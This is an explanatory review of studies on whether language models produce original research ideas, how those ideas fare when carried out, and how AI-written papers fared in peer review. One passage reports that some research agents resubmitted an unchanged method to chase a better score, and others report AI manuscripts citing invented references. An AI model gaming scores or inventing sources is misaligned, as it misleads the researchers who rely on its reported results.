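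Differences between fields and career stages were smaller. Medical researchers were the most willing to pursue AI ideas and social scientists the least, with a gap of 0.23 points after adjusting for the quality ratings. Highly cited scientists were less willing than rarely cited ones, although they didn't rate the ideas as worse. This reluctance was mostly confined to social science, where the most cited researchers were about 0.5 points less willing than the least cited, compared with less than 0.1 points in biology.

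Social scientists also gave AI ideas the lowest scores for novelty, feasibility and probability. Bao and colleagues suggest that a language model does best where researchers broadly agree on a theory, because its training text is then more consistent. Social scientists often work with several competing explanations and with findings that hold only in particular settings. But they may also be harsher judges of any hypothesis, and because they didn't rate human ideas in the same survey, it isn't possible to tell which explanation is right.

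### The missing null hypotheses

Bao and colleagues also compared the human and AI hypotheses without using the ratings. They trained a program to detect null hypotheses, which claim that there is no effect, such as that a drug does not change survival. People rarely proposed null hypotheses, and all 26 models did so less often than people. Even the two models that could search the web almost never proposed one.

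The likely cause is that journals prefer positive results, so models learn from text that contains few null claims. Scientists also learn from failed experiments and laboratory conversations that nobody writes up. Bao and colleagues argue that proposing a null hypothesis also takes some understanding of what the field expects, because it is only interesting if people thought there was an effect. A researcher who relies on a model for suggestions may therefore see few that challenge an accepted relationship.

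Bao and colleagues looked for a wider effect in 39 million papers in medicine and social science. The share of abstracts with no null claims had been falling, but it rose after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The timing fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because journals, funders and research topics also changed in those years.

### Many ideas of the same kind

Si and colleagues had found that only about 5% of their agent's seed ideas were distinct. Bao and colleagues found that different models also propose similar ideas. When given the same puzzle, models that answer directly proposed hypotheses that were more alike than those of any other group, and two models from the same company were no more alike than two from different companies. The scientists in the survey didn't see this similarity because the researchers chose five hypotheses for each of them that differed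 as much as possible.

In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) examined the kinds of ideas models produce. They started from 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each one, they identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired it and gave those papers' titles and abstracts to nine models. The models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were much newer than the one in the ideation study. Each model wrote a new idea as a motivation and a method, and a language model summarised the published paper's idea in the same form.

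Another language model then sorted every idea into one of seven kinds of motivation and one of seven kinds of method. Two of the researchers checked its labels on 150 papers and mostly agreed with them. Apart from this check, people did not judge the ideas, so the study does not show how good they are.

The biggest difference was that the models proposed combining existing research much more often than people did. Only 12.1% of human ideas began from the observation that two lines of research were disconnected, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% of the models' ideas. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 5.1% of human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the models' ideas. When the researchers summarized ideas in one sentence each, the main verb was "integrate" for 34.2% of the ideas from two of the models and 2.35% of the human ideas. People were about ten times as likely as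 the models to propose replacing something, such as one faulty component of an existing method.

To summarise the gap in one number, Chen and colleagues used the total variation distance. If *h*₁ to *h*₇ are the shares of human ideas in the seven categories, and *m*₁ to *m*₇ are a model's shares, then

distance = ½ × (|*h*₁ − *m*₁| + |*h*₂ − *m*₂| + … + |*h*₇ − *m*₇|)

The result is the fraction of a model's ideas that would have to change category to match the human pattern. For motivations, it ranged from 0.348 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the closest match, to 0.521 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

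The task may encourage this habit of connecting papers, because it gives a model several papers and asks it to find gaps across them. But Chen and colleagues found the same preference when they tried other instructions. When they gave two models summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts, the ideas moved slightly further from the human pattern. The comparison is still uneven, because the human ideas had survived months of work and peer review, while each model wrote its idea in a single attempt. Researchers may think of many ways to combine two methods and drop most of them before writing a paper.

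The two studies disagree about whether reasoning widens the range of a model's ideas. Bao and colleagues found a wider range among reasoning models, whereas Chen and colleagues found a narrower one when they switched on the reasoning mode of two models. For one of them, Qwen3-8B, the share of ideas about disconnected research rose from 49.7% to 71.1%. Both studies may be right, because they measured range differently. Bao and colleagues measured how far apart the hypotheses were in meaning. Chen and colleagues counted categories, and two ideas on distant subjects can fall into the same category if both propose to combine existing methods. However, Chen and colleagues isolated the effect of reasoning better, because they compared each model with itself, while Bao and colleagues compared models that differ in many other ways.

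### When experts compared research questions

Experts did compare AI output with published work in another study, *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026). It covered research questions, which come before any decision about method. The researchers used language models to reconstruct the questions behind 746 recent computer science papers. They then gave AI models the earlier work that each paper built on and asked for five new questions.

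Two experts compared 50 pairs of questions, each containing the question from a published paper and the best of five from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Without knowing which was which, they chose the less obvious question, the one other researchers would be less likely to think of after reading the same background. The first expert chose the published paper's question 39 times and the AI's 7 times, with 4 ties. The second chose the paper's question 28 times and the AI's 19 times, with 3 ties. A split as uneven as 28 to 19 would happen by luck about one time in four, so only the first expert's preference is clear on its own. The experts gave the same verdict on 60% of pairs, compared with about 50% expected by chance given how often each expert gave each verdict.

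The experts said many of the AI questions sounded as though they addressed a gap in the literature but were narrow and tied too closely to the background papers. They thought many proposed only a small change to what one of those papers had done. Language models judging the same pairs preferred the AI questions.

Sinhahajari and colleagues then removed some restrictive instructions and tried again with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The experts found the new questions broader but still preferred the published papers' questions, by 31 to 12 and by 28 to 18. The original instructions were therefore part of the problem but probably not all of it.

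The published questions had the advantage of coming from highly cited papers, which are some of the field's more successful research. A language model also derived each published question from the finished paper, so it fit the results more neatly than the questions researchers usually start with. The comparison was easier for the AI in the ideation study, where most of the human writers thought of an idea on the spot. This may explain much of the difference between the two results.

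Sinhahajari and colleagues also tested whether software could detect the narrowness that the experts described. They expected the AI questions to be closer in meaning to the background papers than the published questions were, but found the opposite. Similarity scores measure shared subject matter, and a broad question about a paper's central topic can overlap with the paper more than a small question about one detail. Bao and colleagues measured the range of ideas with the same kind of score, so their results may not match an expert's judgment of that range.

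### New compared with what?

The studies reach different answers largely because they compare the ideas with different things.

| Study | What "new" means | What the judges knew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation study | Unlike the papers a reviewer knows or finds in a short search | Not told who or what wrote the idea | AI ideas scored higher than human ideas |
| Gupta and Pruthi | No earlier source after a determined search | Told to presume plagiarism | 24% had a source that its authors confirmed |
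| Bao and colleagues | Goes beyond the background text supplied | Told that the ideas came from AI | Middling scores, with no human ideas to compare |
| Chen and colleagues | No novelty score; the study compares kinds of idea | A language model sorted the ideas | AI ideas covered a narrower range |
| Sinhahajari and colleagues | Less obvious than a question behind a published paper | Not told which question came from AI | Both experts preferred the published questions, one of them narrowly |

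None of these results directly contradicts the ideation study. Its reviewers could easily have missed a similar earlier method when the AI used different terms, because people search the literature by keyword.

AI ideas can also score high on novelty despite their narrow range. A huge number of pairs of methods have never been combined, so a model that keeps proposing combinations can produce a new one almost every time. But a research group that took all its projects from such a model would neglect other kinds of work, such as finding out why a method fails or testing whether an accepted effect exists.

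The later studies weaken the stronger claim that language models have more original ideas than researchers. To support it, experts would have to search thoroughly for the sources of both human and AI ideas without knowing which were which. The researchers would also have to submit ideas they had chosen to pursue.

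## Do the ideas hold up once researchers carry them out?

A literature search can settle whether an idea is new, but finding out whether it works requires running experiments. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers each carry out one proposal from the ideation study, and other experts then reviewed the finished projects. The AI ideas had scored higher than the human ones as proposals, but after execution they scored slightly lower, by a margin that could be due to chance.

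### Turning proposals into projects

Participants named their preferred topics, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them an idea from those topics, so nobody could pick the most promising proposal. Nineteen people received a human idea and 24 received an AI idea, without knowing which kind they had. The researchers registered their design and hypotheses in advance.

Each participant had three months to write the code, run the experiments and describe them in a paper of at least four pages. The work took about 100 hours on average. Participants could change details of the experiments, such as the test data, but not the proposed method. They had to list every change so the researchers could check it. One person found a proposal so vague that they had to invent parts of the method, and the researchers removed that project.

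Next, 58 reviewers read the papers and code and wrote 181 reviews, four or five for each project, without knowing where the ideas came from. They gave scores from 1 to 10 on a form much like the ideation study's. The main difference was that they judged effectiveness from results instead of predicting it. They also scored soundness, which covers whether the method is technically correct and the experiments well designed. They saw an outline of the original proposal only at the end, when they rated how faithfully the project had followed it.

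One human idea was to make a language model act as though it had forgotten dangerous knowledge. The proposal gave four copies of a model different jobs: sorting the questions, answering the harmless ones, deflecting the rest and checking each answer. In the finished paper, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology falls from 70.9% to 26.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while accuracy on a general knowledge test falls only from 61.3% to 58.4%. Reviewers gave the project an average overall score of 5.3, still below the acceptance threshold of a major conference.

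### Scores before and after

The table gives the average score across ideas at each stage. The last column shows how much more scores fell for AI ideas than for human ideas.

| Score (1 to 10) | Human, before | Human, after | AI, before | AI, after | Extra fall for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 | 1.83 |
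| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 | 1.35 |

Si and colleagues use the term "ideation-execution gap" for the change in an idea's scores between the idea stage and the execution stage. The gap was significantly larger for AI ideas than for human ideas on all four measures, even after a correction for testing several measures at once. For effectiveness, the AI ideas' score fell by 1.878 points, from 6.003 to 4.125, while the human ideas' score fell by 0.051, from 4.833 to 4.782.

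The evidence on the final scores is weaker. When each review counts as a data point, the human ideas did significantly better on excitement, effectiveness, soundness and overall score, but not on novelty. When each idea counts as one data point, which is a stricter test, none of the differences in final scores is significant. The study therefore gives good evidence that the AI ideas lost their lead, but doesn't establish that the human ideas turned out better.

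Neither group did well. On the overall scale, a 3 is a clear rejection and a 4 is "Ok but not good enough". Overall scores overlap heavily among the eight randomly selected projects the paper presents, ranging from 3.0 to 5.3 for the three human ideas and from 2.3 to 5.0 for the five AI ideas.

### Why the change gives a clearer result than the final score

Ideas vary widely in quality, which makes it hard to compare two small groups. Si and colleagues argue that subtracting each idea's earlier score from its later one removes much of this variation, because every idea then serves as its own baseline. That is the usual reason for measuring patients before and after a treatment. It depends on how strongly the two scores are correlated:

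variance of the change = variance before + variance after − 2 × *r* × SD before × SD after

Here SD is the standard deviation and *r* is the correlation between the earlier and later scores. If scores are equally spread out at both stages, the change varies less than the final score only when *r* is above 0.5. In the execution study, *r* was nowhere near that high:

| Correlation between scores before and after | AI ideas | Human ideas |
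|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Excitement | −0.32 | 0.21 |
| Effectiveness | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Overall | −0.09 | 0.16 |

Subtraction therefore probably added noise. The result is still clearer because the change is a larger quantity, the sum of the AI ideas' initial lead and their final deficit. On effectiveness, they started 1.170 points ahead and finished 0.657 behind, which gives the 1.827 above. Nearly two-thirds of that gap is the early lead. The significant result shows that reviewers overrated the AI proposals relative to the human ones, which could be true even if the two sets of ideas were equally good.

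### Can a proposal's score predict its results?

The low correlations also mean that a proposal's score was a poor predictor of how reviewers would score the finished project. This was true of human ideas as well. Their average scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness barely changed, but the scores of individual ideas rose or fell.

With so few projects, though, a moderate relationship could easily go unnoticed. To be statistically significant, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.40 in either direction among 24 ideas, and stronger than about 0.46 among 19. Even the correlation of −0.32 for excitement about AI ideas may be due to chance.

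Disagreement among reviewers further weakens the correlation between their scores and the outcomes of experiments. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), a study of a system that writes research proposals, two experts' scores for the same 50 AI proposals had a correlation of 0.56.

Two more studies found that the text of an idea can mislead a judge. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, compared 26 pairs of ideas, each with one version that researchers had carried out and one untested rewrite. A judge who saw only the text preferred the rewrite in ten pairs, and access to a literature search did not prevent this. Some of those rewrites might have worked if researchers had tried them.

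*HindSight* (2026) checks whether AI ideas resemble research that people later did, which avoids the need to run experiments. Ideas that a language model rated as more novel were less likely to match later work (correlation −0.29), while ideas it rated as more feasible were more likely to match (0.25). This is a loose test of quality, because it penalises a good idea that nobody else has had. But feasibility hardly affected the overall scores in the ideation study, so reviewers there may have given it too little weight.

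### Did the participants spoil the AI ideas?

Si and colleagues first checked whether changes made while carrying out the AI ideas had weakened them. Participants changed an average of 2.9 things in each human idea and 3.1 in each AI idea. They replaced old models with newer ones, added comparisons and filled in missing instructions. Some changes were unavoidable. For example, one AI proposal, *Contrastive Semantic Pivot Prompting*, relied on a collection of ethical dilemmas that does not exist.

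Six AI ideas proposed hiring experts or native speakers to judge a model's answers, but the participants used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. No human ideas were changed this way. In *Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting*, the planned study with native speakers was a major reason for the proposal's high excitement scores. In the finished project, a language model did the judging, and a reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation.

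The missing human studies can't explain the overall result, even though the AI proposals had earned credit for work that a small project didn't have the resources to do. When the researchers left out all six ideas, the AI ideas' average fall in effectiveness grew slightly, from 1.88 to 1.92 points, because those six had fallen a little less than the other 18.

### What reviewers saw in the finished work

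Si and colleagues put more weight on a second explanation, that a finished project gives reviewers more to criticise. They sorted the written comments by subject and compared the two stages. Reviewers of proposals often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that *Conceptual Pivot Prompting*, an AI idea for reducing social bias, would be a solid paper assuming "the experiments are successful and thorough".

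Reviewers of the finished projects could judge actual results instead of assuming them. One found that *Empathetic Cascading Networks* hardly improved on asking a model to be empathetic. Others objected that a method was expensive to run, or that a paper compared its method only with the simplest alternatives. Reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked missing comparisons, high costs and limited usefulness in other settings.

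Reviewers gave effectiveness similar weight before and after the ideas were carried out. Its correlation with the overall score was 0.642 for proposals and 0.654 for finished projects. But with finished projects, reviewers could see the results instead of guessing at them.

Human ideas also received closer scrutiny, which may explain why their overall score fell by 0.63 points while their other scores held steady. Scrutiny can explain the larger fall in AI scores only if readers had been more optimistic about the AI proposals, which is plausible given how vague many of them were. Readers can imagine a good version of a vague plan, but the participants had to build a specific one. Execution may also have made it easier to recognise a familiar method under an unusual name, which would account for the fall in the AI ideas' novelty scores. The second group of reviewers could count papers published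 up to December 2024 as existing work, five months later than the first group, but the human ideas' novelty scores did not fall under the same rule.

### Other possible explanations

Regression to the mean could account for part of the gap. An idea that scores unusually high because it happened to get generous reviewers will tend to score lower the next time, even if the idea hasn't changed. The 24 AI ideas do seem to have been a lucky sample. Across the whole ideation study, AI ideas averaged about 5.5 for expected effectiveness and human ideas about 5.1, but those in the execution study averaged 6.0 and 4.8. Measured from the averages for the whole study, the AI ideas would have fallen by about 1.4 points and the human ideas by about 0.3. The difference between the two drops would then be about 1 point instead of 1.8. The same adjustment makes little difference for novelty.

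Selection may have had a similar effect, because only the AI ideas had been picked by ranking many proposals. Stricter filtering by appearance will leave a larger share of ideas that merely look good. This could make AI ideas disappoint when carried out, even if the model's typical idea were no worse than a person's. The problem would also arise in practice, because a system that generates thousands of ideas has to filter them somehow.

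The people who carried out the ideas also differed. Those given AI ideas rated their familiarity with the topic slightly higher than those given human ideas (3.4 out of 5, compared with 2.9), but they spent less time on the work, an average of 94 hours compared with 113. They may have tried less hard, or they may have had less to do because a method clearly wasn't working. Reviewers rated the two groups almost equally for code quality and faithfulness to the proposal, which suggests similar care. But they rated the AI projects lower for soundness, at 4.73 compared with 5.38. That score reflects both how well the participant ran the project and how good the original experiment plan was, so either could explain the difference.

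Of the 66 people who started, 23 did not finish. Si and colleagues attribute one dropout to a vague proposal and the rest to personal reasons. But people may also be quicker to leave a project that is going badly, so the finished projects may include too few of the worst ideas. The study would then understate how far the scores of AI ideas fall if more of the missing ideas came from AI, and overstate the drop if more came from people.

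The execution study also differs from ordinary research because it barred researchers from changing the method. Li and Chen traced eight real projects and found that the decisive change to each idea came from a specific result or paper the researchers came across during the project. The execution study tested first drafts of ideas, so a rough idea that needed one good revision would have failed.

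The study also inherited the ideation study's narrow scope, with ideas about prompting only and a single model from 2024.

### Letting software carry out the ideas

Later researchers have tested newer models by automating the work that took the 43 participants about 100 hours each. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that takes a written idea, has a language model change an existing program to match it, runs the program and returns a score. They asked Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 to train a small language model from scratch as efficiently as possible and, separately, to find a better way of teaching a small model mathematics.

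The models worked in rounds. After each round they received the scores of earlier ideas, then combined the successful ones or tried something different. Some ideas only adjusted existing settings, while others needed new code. On the mathematics task, the standard method reached 48.0% accuracy. The ideas that needed new code averaged less, between 44.5% and 46.5% depending on the model, but each model's best idea of this kind reached between 60.0% and 67.4%.

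This suggests another way to use a model's ideas. If they are easy to test and can be scored clearly, most can fail as long as a few succeed. On one task, the best AI solution reached 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford graduate course that had set the same task. On the other, the best AI solution cut training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the leading human entry on a public leaderboard took 2.1 minutes.

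The experiment also shows that an idea's success depends heavily on which model implements it. Of Claude Sonnet 4.5's mathematics ideas, 84% ran and produced a result when it wrote the code itself, compared with only 42% when GPT-5 wrote the code for the same ideas. Si and colleagues did not test whether the winning methods work on larger models or other data. Reviewers also did not score the ideas in advance, so the study can't show whether newer models have a smaller ideation-execution gap.

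*Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) compares two idea-generating systems by using the same software to carry out their ideas. Judges had rated the newer system's ideas as less feasible than those of The AI Scientist-v2, a successor to Lu and colleagues' system. Yet on the BioXArena benchmark, the newer system's executed ideas won 64.8% of their head-to-head comparisons, while The AI Scientist-v2's won 53.7% and a human reference solution won 72.2%. The feasibility ratings may have been wrong, but the judges had rated different ideas from the ones the software carried out.

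### A newer model against experienced researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, also carried out human ideas. They collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers for reducing seven unwanted behaviours in language models, such as deceiving users or agreeing with whatever a user believes. The researchers had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and spent up to eight hours on each idea. The team then trained small models according to each idea and scored them on public tests. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the same problems.

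The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But unlike the researchers, the agents could see their scores and try again. The AI result for each behaviour was also the best of about 150 attempts, compared with about four human ideas. Some of those 150 will have scored well by luck, and a few agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. Two of the team's three members also have ties to Anthropic, which makes Claude.

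For three of the seven behaviours, none of the human ideas produced any improvement without damaging the model's general abilities. Experienced researchers' first ideas often fail too, at least when nobody can revise them.

In a second experiment, the agents began 30 searches from the researchers' ideas and 30 from directions they chose themselves, and the two sets of searches did about equally well. Chen and colleagues also ran two searches in which the agents could test only methods that a language model rated as novel. In separate audits of the trained models' behaviour, the more novel method did much better at reducing attempts to gain power, but worse at reducing flattery.

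## Have AI-written papers passed ordinary peer review?

In the execution study, people ran the experiments and wrote the papers, and the reviewers knew they were taking part in a research project. Some developers have run a more public test by submitting papers written by their systems to real workshops and conferences. In the best-documented case by far, reviewers at a 2025 ICLR workshop scored one such paper above the acceptance threshold. Two companies have announced other acceptances, including one at a main conference.

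### Three AI papers at an ICLR workshop

Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the Tokyo company Sakana AI, submitted three papers written by The AI Scientist-v2, the successor to Lu and colleagues' system. They submitted them to an ICLR 2025 workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which collects negative results and unexpected findings in machine learning.

The system writes its own starting program, whereas its predecessor used a human-written template. It then explores changes to the program as a branching tree, running several versions at once, repairing some that crash and refining some that work. The work has four stages: getting a basic version to run, tuning its settings, running the main experiments, and testing how much each component matters. At the end of each stage, a language model picks the best version as the starting point for the next. A paper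 took between several hours and 15 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the code and GPT-4o gave feedback.

People made several choices during the process. The team gave the system the workshop's theme, and it produced about 20 ideas. They then asked for ideas about practical fields such as agriculture and public health, and got about 20 more. From these, the team picked three that suited the workshop and looked interesting. The system carried out each of the three several times from different random starting points and wrote a full paper each time. The team submitted the best paper for each idea. Nobody edited the code, results, figures or text.

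A later paper, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), describes the selection in more detail and lists three criteria: whether the idea fitted the workshop, whether the code ran without errors and did what the idea called for, and whether the formatting was correct. The code check matters most because conference reviewers seldom look at code. The submitted papers had therefore already passed a stricter check of their code than they were about to face in peer review.

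The workshop received 43 submissions, including these three. Organisers warned reviewers in advance that some submissions might be AI-generated and let them decline to review such papers. Reviewers did not learn which papers were AI-generated, and heard about the experiment only afterwards.

One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The other two, on mislabelled training data and on detecting crop pests, scored too low. The team had agreed beforehand to withdraw any successful paper, so the first paper passed the initial round of peer review but never reached the meta-review or received a final decision. The organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it.

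The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions that year, while ICLR's main conference accepted 32%. One acceptance in three is below the workshop's rate, but three papers are too few for a comparison. If three ordinary submissions each had a 70% chance, one or none would get in about 22% of the time. Sakana's researchers reviewed the papers themselves and agreed with the workshop's decisions, but they thought none of the papers was good enough for the main conference.

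### What the reviewers missed

The successful paper is about helping a neural network handle new combinations of familiar parts, such as an unseen arithmetic expression built from numbers and operators that appeared in its training data. The system tried adding a training penalty that discourages the network's internal representation from changing much between one symbol and the next. The penalty did not significantly improve the results and sometimes made them worse. The network did worse on expressions with more operators, with or without the penalty.

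Many venues would have rejected a paper about a method that failed. This workshop had asked for such papers, which made it a favourable place to test a system whose ideas often don't work.

The reviewers liked the clear account of a negative result but wanted a better explanation of why the penalty should have helped, and tests on other tasks and other kinds of network. The experiments used only an LSTM, an older design for processing sequences, and only artificial arithmetic problems. The system's original plan also included machine translation, the interpretation of written questions, and comparisons with rival methods.

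Sakana's researchers found more serious faults when they read the code. About 57% of the data overlapped between the training set and the test set. A network can do well on problems it has already seen without being able to generalise, so the overlap undermines a paper about generalisation. It also weakens the negative result, because any benefit on unfamiliar problems would have been harder to detect if more than half of the test problems were familiar.

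The paper also reported 100% accuracy for a version of the network with attention, a mechanism that lets it focus on the most relevant symbols. The team's extra tests showed that this version scored perfectly mainly because the task was easy, and that accuracy fell sharply on harder problems. One figure contradicted the text, another figure's caption described it incorrectly, and the references omitted the 1997 paper that introduced the LSTM.

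At least one reviewer seems to have misunderstood the method. The penalty applied to the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the symbols before the network processes them. The team warned that the paper's wording could lead readers to think it applied to the network's hidden states, the running memory it updates after each symbol. The reviewer who gave the 7 described a penalty on the hidden state, called squeezing that state an interesting idea, and claimed to be confident but not certain. Another reviewer, who gave a 6, chose a confidence rating that allows for having misunderstood central parts of the paper.

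In *Sakana AI claims first fully AI-generated paper passes peer review*, Buntz (2025) says that reviewers spotted the confusion over hidden states and the contradictory claim about attention. Neither of the two published reviews mentions these problems, although the Sakana team's own assessment includes both. The third reviewer did not reply when the team asked for permission to publish their review.

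These faults don't mean the reviewers were careless by workshop standards. They judged a four-page paper on its text, and the worst fault was in the code. But their scores show only that the paper read like a reasonable workshop submission, not that its findings were sound.

### Carl and Zochi

Autoscience claimed such a success before Sakana did. On 3 March 2025, it announced that its research agent, Carl, had several papers accepted at ICLR workshops, and it called Carl the first AI system to produce peer-reviewed research. Buntz's article about Sakana appeared twelve days later. Its editor soon added a note about Autoscience's earlier claim and said the magazine was looking into both claims.

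Which company came first depends partly on how much human help each system had. Yamada and colleagues class Carl among the systems that work with some human oversight and reserve the phrase "fully AI-generated" for their own paper, a distinction that serves their interests. People also chose the ideas and the finished papers in their project, though they argue that this is management rather than a contribution to the science.

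Zochi, from the company Intology, appears to have the most impressive result. Intology reported that ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing, had accepted one of Zochi's papers for its main proceedings, a much harder test than a workshop. However, Kirgis and colleagues note that people helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and reply to the conference's reviewers. According to Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, people also verified Zochi's results.

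These contributions could have affected the decision. Checking the results removes the kind of error that Sakana's researchers found in their system's code. A good rebuttal can persuade a reviewer to raise a score, and writing one means defending choices that the system made. The acceptance therefore doesn't show that Zochi could have got a paper into ACL without its developers' help.

Anyone can check whether a conference accepted a paper, but outsiders usually have to rely on the developer's account of how much of the work the AI did. For Carl and Zochi, that account comes mainly from their developers, Autoscience and Intology. Sakana published its system's code, the data from the workshop experiment, and its own criticisms of all three papers, so other researchers can check much more of its account.

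### Manuscripts that editors stopped

In two cases from 2026, the papers never reached reviewers. *記者用AI產出兩篇科學稿，IEEE期刊預檢發現引用問題* (林, 2026) describes a test by the journalist Benjamin Skuse, who wrote about it for the magazine IEEE Spectrum. With permission from the journal IEEE Access, he sent it two AI-written manuscripts about optical solitons, which are pulses or beams of light that keep their shape as they travel.

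Skuse used the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini to assemble the first manuscript, which described a study that nobody had carried out. One of the journal's checking tools flagged 12 invented references, and another could not verify 24. A physicist who works on solitons thought the manuscript looked professional but doubted some of its physical claims. He had worked with Skuse before, so his assessment was not blind.

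For the second manuscript, Skuse used FARS, an automated research system that planned a study, ran the computations and wrote the paper. The journal's executive editor, Jenny Mahoney, found no invented references this time. She said the journal would still have rejected the paper because it relied so heavily on unreviewed preprints. She also noticed that the figures had meaningless labels and other oddities, which the checking tools had missed.

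The two manuscripts failed for different reasons. Software can catch an invented reference by looking it up, so a system that takes its references from a real database will avoid that error. Mahoney's objections to the second manuscript required a person to examine it. Neither case shows whether specialist reviewers would have accepted the science, and nobody has independently verified FARS's results.

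The second case comes from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal whose editors screen submissions before sending them to reviewers. 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026) recounts how one of TMLR's editors-in-chief, Nihar Shah, picked ten papers that were about to be desk-rejected in August 2026 and asked their authors to talk to him first. One author withdrew, one was too busy and one missed the appointment. Shah met the other seven and asked about their notation, claims and experimental design.

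For three of the ten papers, the authors could not answer basic questions about their own work. All ten were eventually rejected. Shah's result fits the suspicion that AI wrote some of the papers but doesn't prove it, since an author may also fail to understand work by a co-author or a hired writer. He also chose papers that editors already considered unfit for review, so the proportion can't be generalized to all submissions.

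Main conferences have accepted papers containing undisclosed AI-written text. The Decoder describes accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers with invented references, including one that cites "John Doe and Jane Smith" and another with 15 such references. These mistakes suggest that authors used a language model for at least part of the writing. They don't show who had the ideas or ran the experiments, so these papers can't count as successes for an automated research system.

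### How many papers did they send?

An acceptance means little unless the developer also says how many papers it submitted. Kirgis and colleagues make this objection to the whole approach, and a simple calculation shows how strong it is. Suppose each of a system's papers has a 10% chance of acceptance, and its developer submits 20. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 12%. So

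chance of at least one acceptance = 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

At the price Lu and colleagues gave for the first AI Scientist, under $15 a paper, the whole batch would cost less than $300.

The table compares this weak system with a much stronger one, whose papers each have a 50% chance.

| Papers submitted | Weak system gets at least one in | Strong system gets at least one in | Strong system's advantage |
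|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% of the time | 50% of the time | 5 times as likely |
| 3 | 27% | 88% | 3.2 times |
| 20 | 88% | over 99.9% | 1.1 times |

An accepted paper is good evidence of a strong system if it was the only one the developer submitted. With 20 submissions, however, a weak system and a strong one would both almost always get at least one paper accepted, so the number of rejections is better evidence of quality. A weak system gets exactly one acceptance from 20 papers about 27% of the time, whereas a strong one does that badly in only about two of every 100,000 such batches. A headline about one accepted paper could therefore describe a poor result.

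The calculation assumes that the papers' chances are independent. Papers from one system may share faults and fail together, which would lower the 88%. But review is also partly luck, so a developer can keep submitting papers until one gets a generous panel.

Sakana's team disclosed that they submitted three papers, and in their 2026 paper Yamada and colleagues add that they tried no other venue. Buntz's report of Carl's acceptances doesn't give the total number of submissions, and neither does Kirgis and colleagues' summary of Zochi's. Even when the total is disclosed, three submissions are too few to show much about a system's usual performance. By a standard calculation, one acceptance in three is consistent with a true acceptance rate anywhere from about 1% to about 91%.

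Yamada and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that survives review, and left the success rate for later work. That is a legitimate question, and one paper is enough to answer it. They also compare their selection to a professor deciding which of many students' work is ready to submit. They argue that without the selection, the system would have produced the same papers among many others, at a higher total cost.

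That argument holds for the successful paper, which would have been identical either way. It is a less convincing defence of the system's independence, because judging which work is ready is part of a professor's job. Someone who ran the system without that help would have about 40 ideas and several versions of each paper, with no reliable way to tell which deserved a reviewer's time. Sakana has built an AI reviewer that might take over this selection, but people did the selecting in this experiment.

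### Consent and reviewers' time

Reviewers in tests like these normally work unpaid, and they agreed to help their colleagues rather than evaluate a company's product. Some have little choice about reviewing at all. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports that ICML requires authors to review other submissions and bans them from using AI to do so. In 2026 the conference rejected hundreds of papers because their authors had broken that ban, not because AI had written the papers. A developer can therefore use AI to produce a submission in hours, while the reviewers have to read it themselves.

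Sakana's team got permission for the experiment from ICLR's leadership, the workshop's organisers and an ethics board at the University of British Columbia. Reviewers were warned in advance about AI-generated papers and could opt out, and the team published only the reviews whose writers agreed. These conditions differed slightly from ordinary review. Reviewers who dislike AI-generated work may have been the ones to opt out, leaving a friendlier panel, but the warning may also have made the remaining reviewers more suspicious.

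Consent also limits how well anyone can answer the objection about undisclosed submissions. Measuring a 10% acceptance rate to within about six percentage points takes around 100 papers, or 300 reviews at three per paper, and most of those papers would deserve rejection. Yamada and colleagues say they could have sent everything the system wrote to peer review instead of choosing papers, but did not want to. Submitting only selected papers spared reviewers that work, but it also means the experiment can't give a success rate.

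### Disclosure rules

Yamada and colleagues withdrew their paper because they did not want to set a precedent before researchers had agreed on rules for AI-generated work. They believe such papers should always carry a label in public. They are less sure about labels during review, since reviewers who know that a machine wrote a paper may not judge it on its merits.

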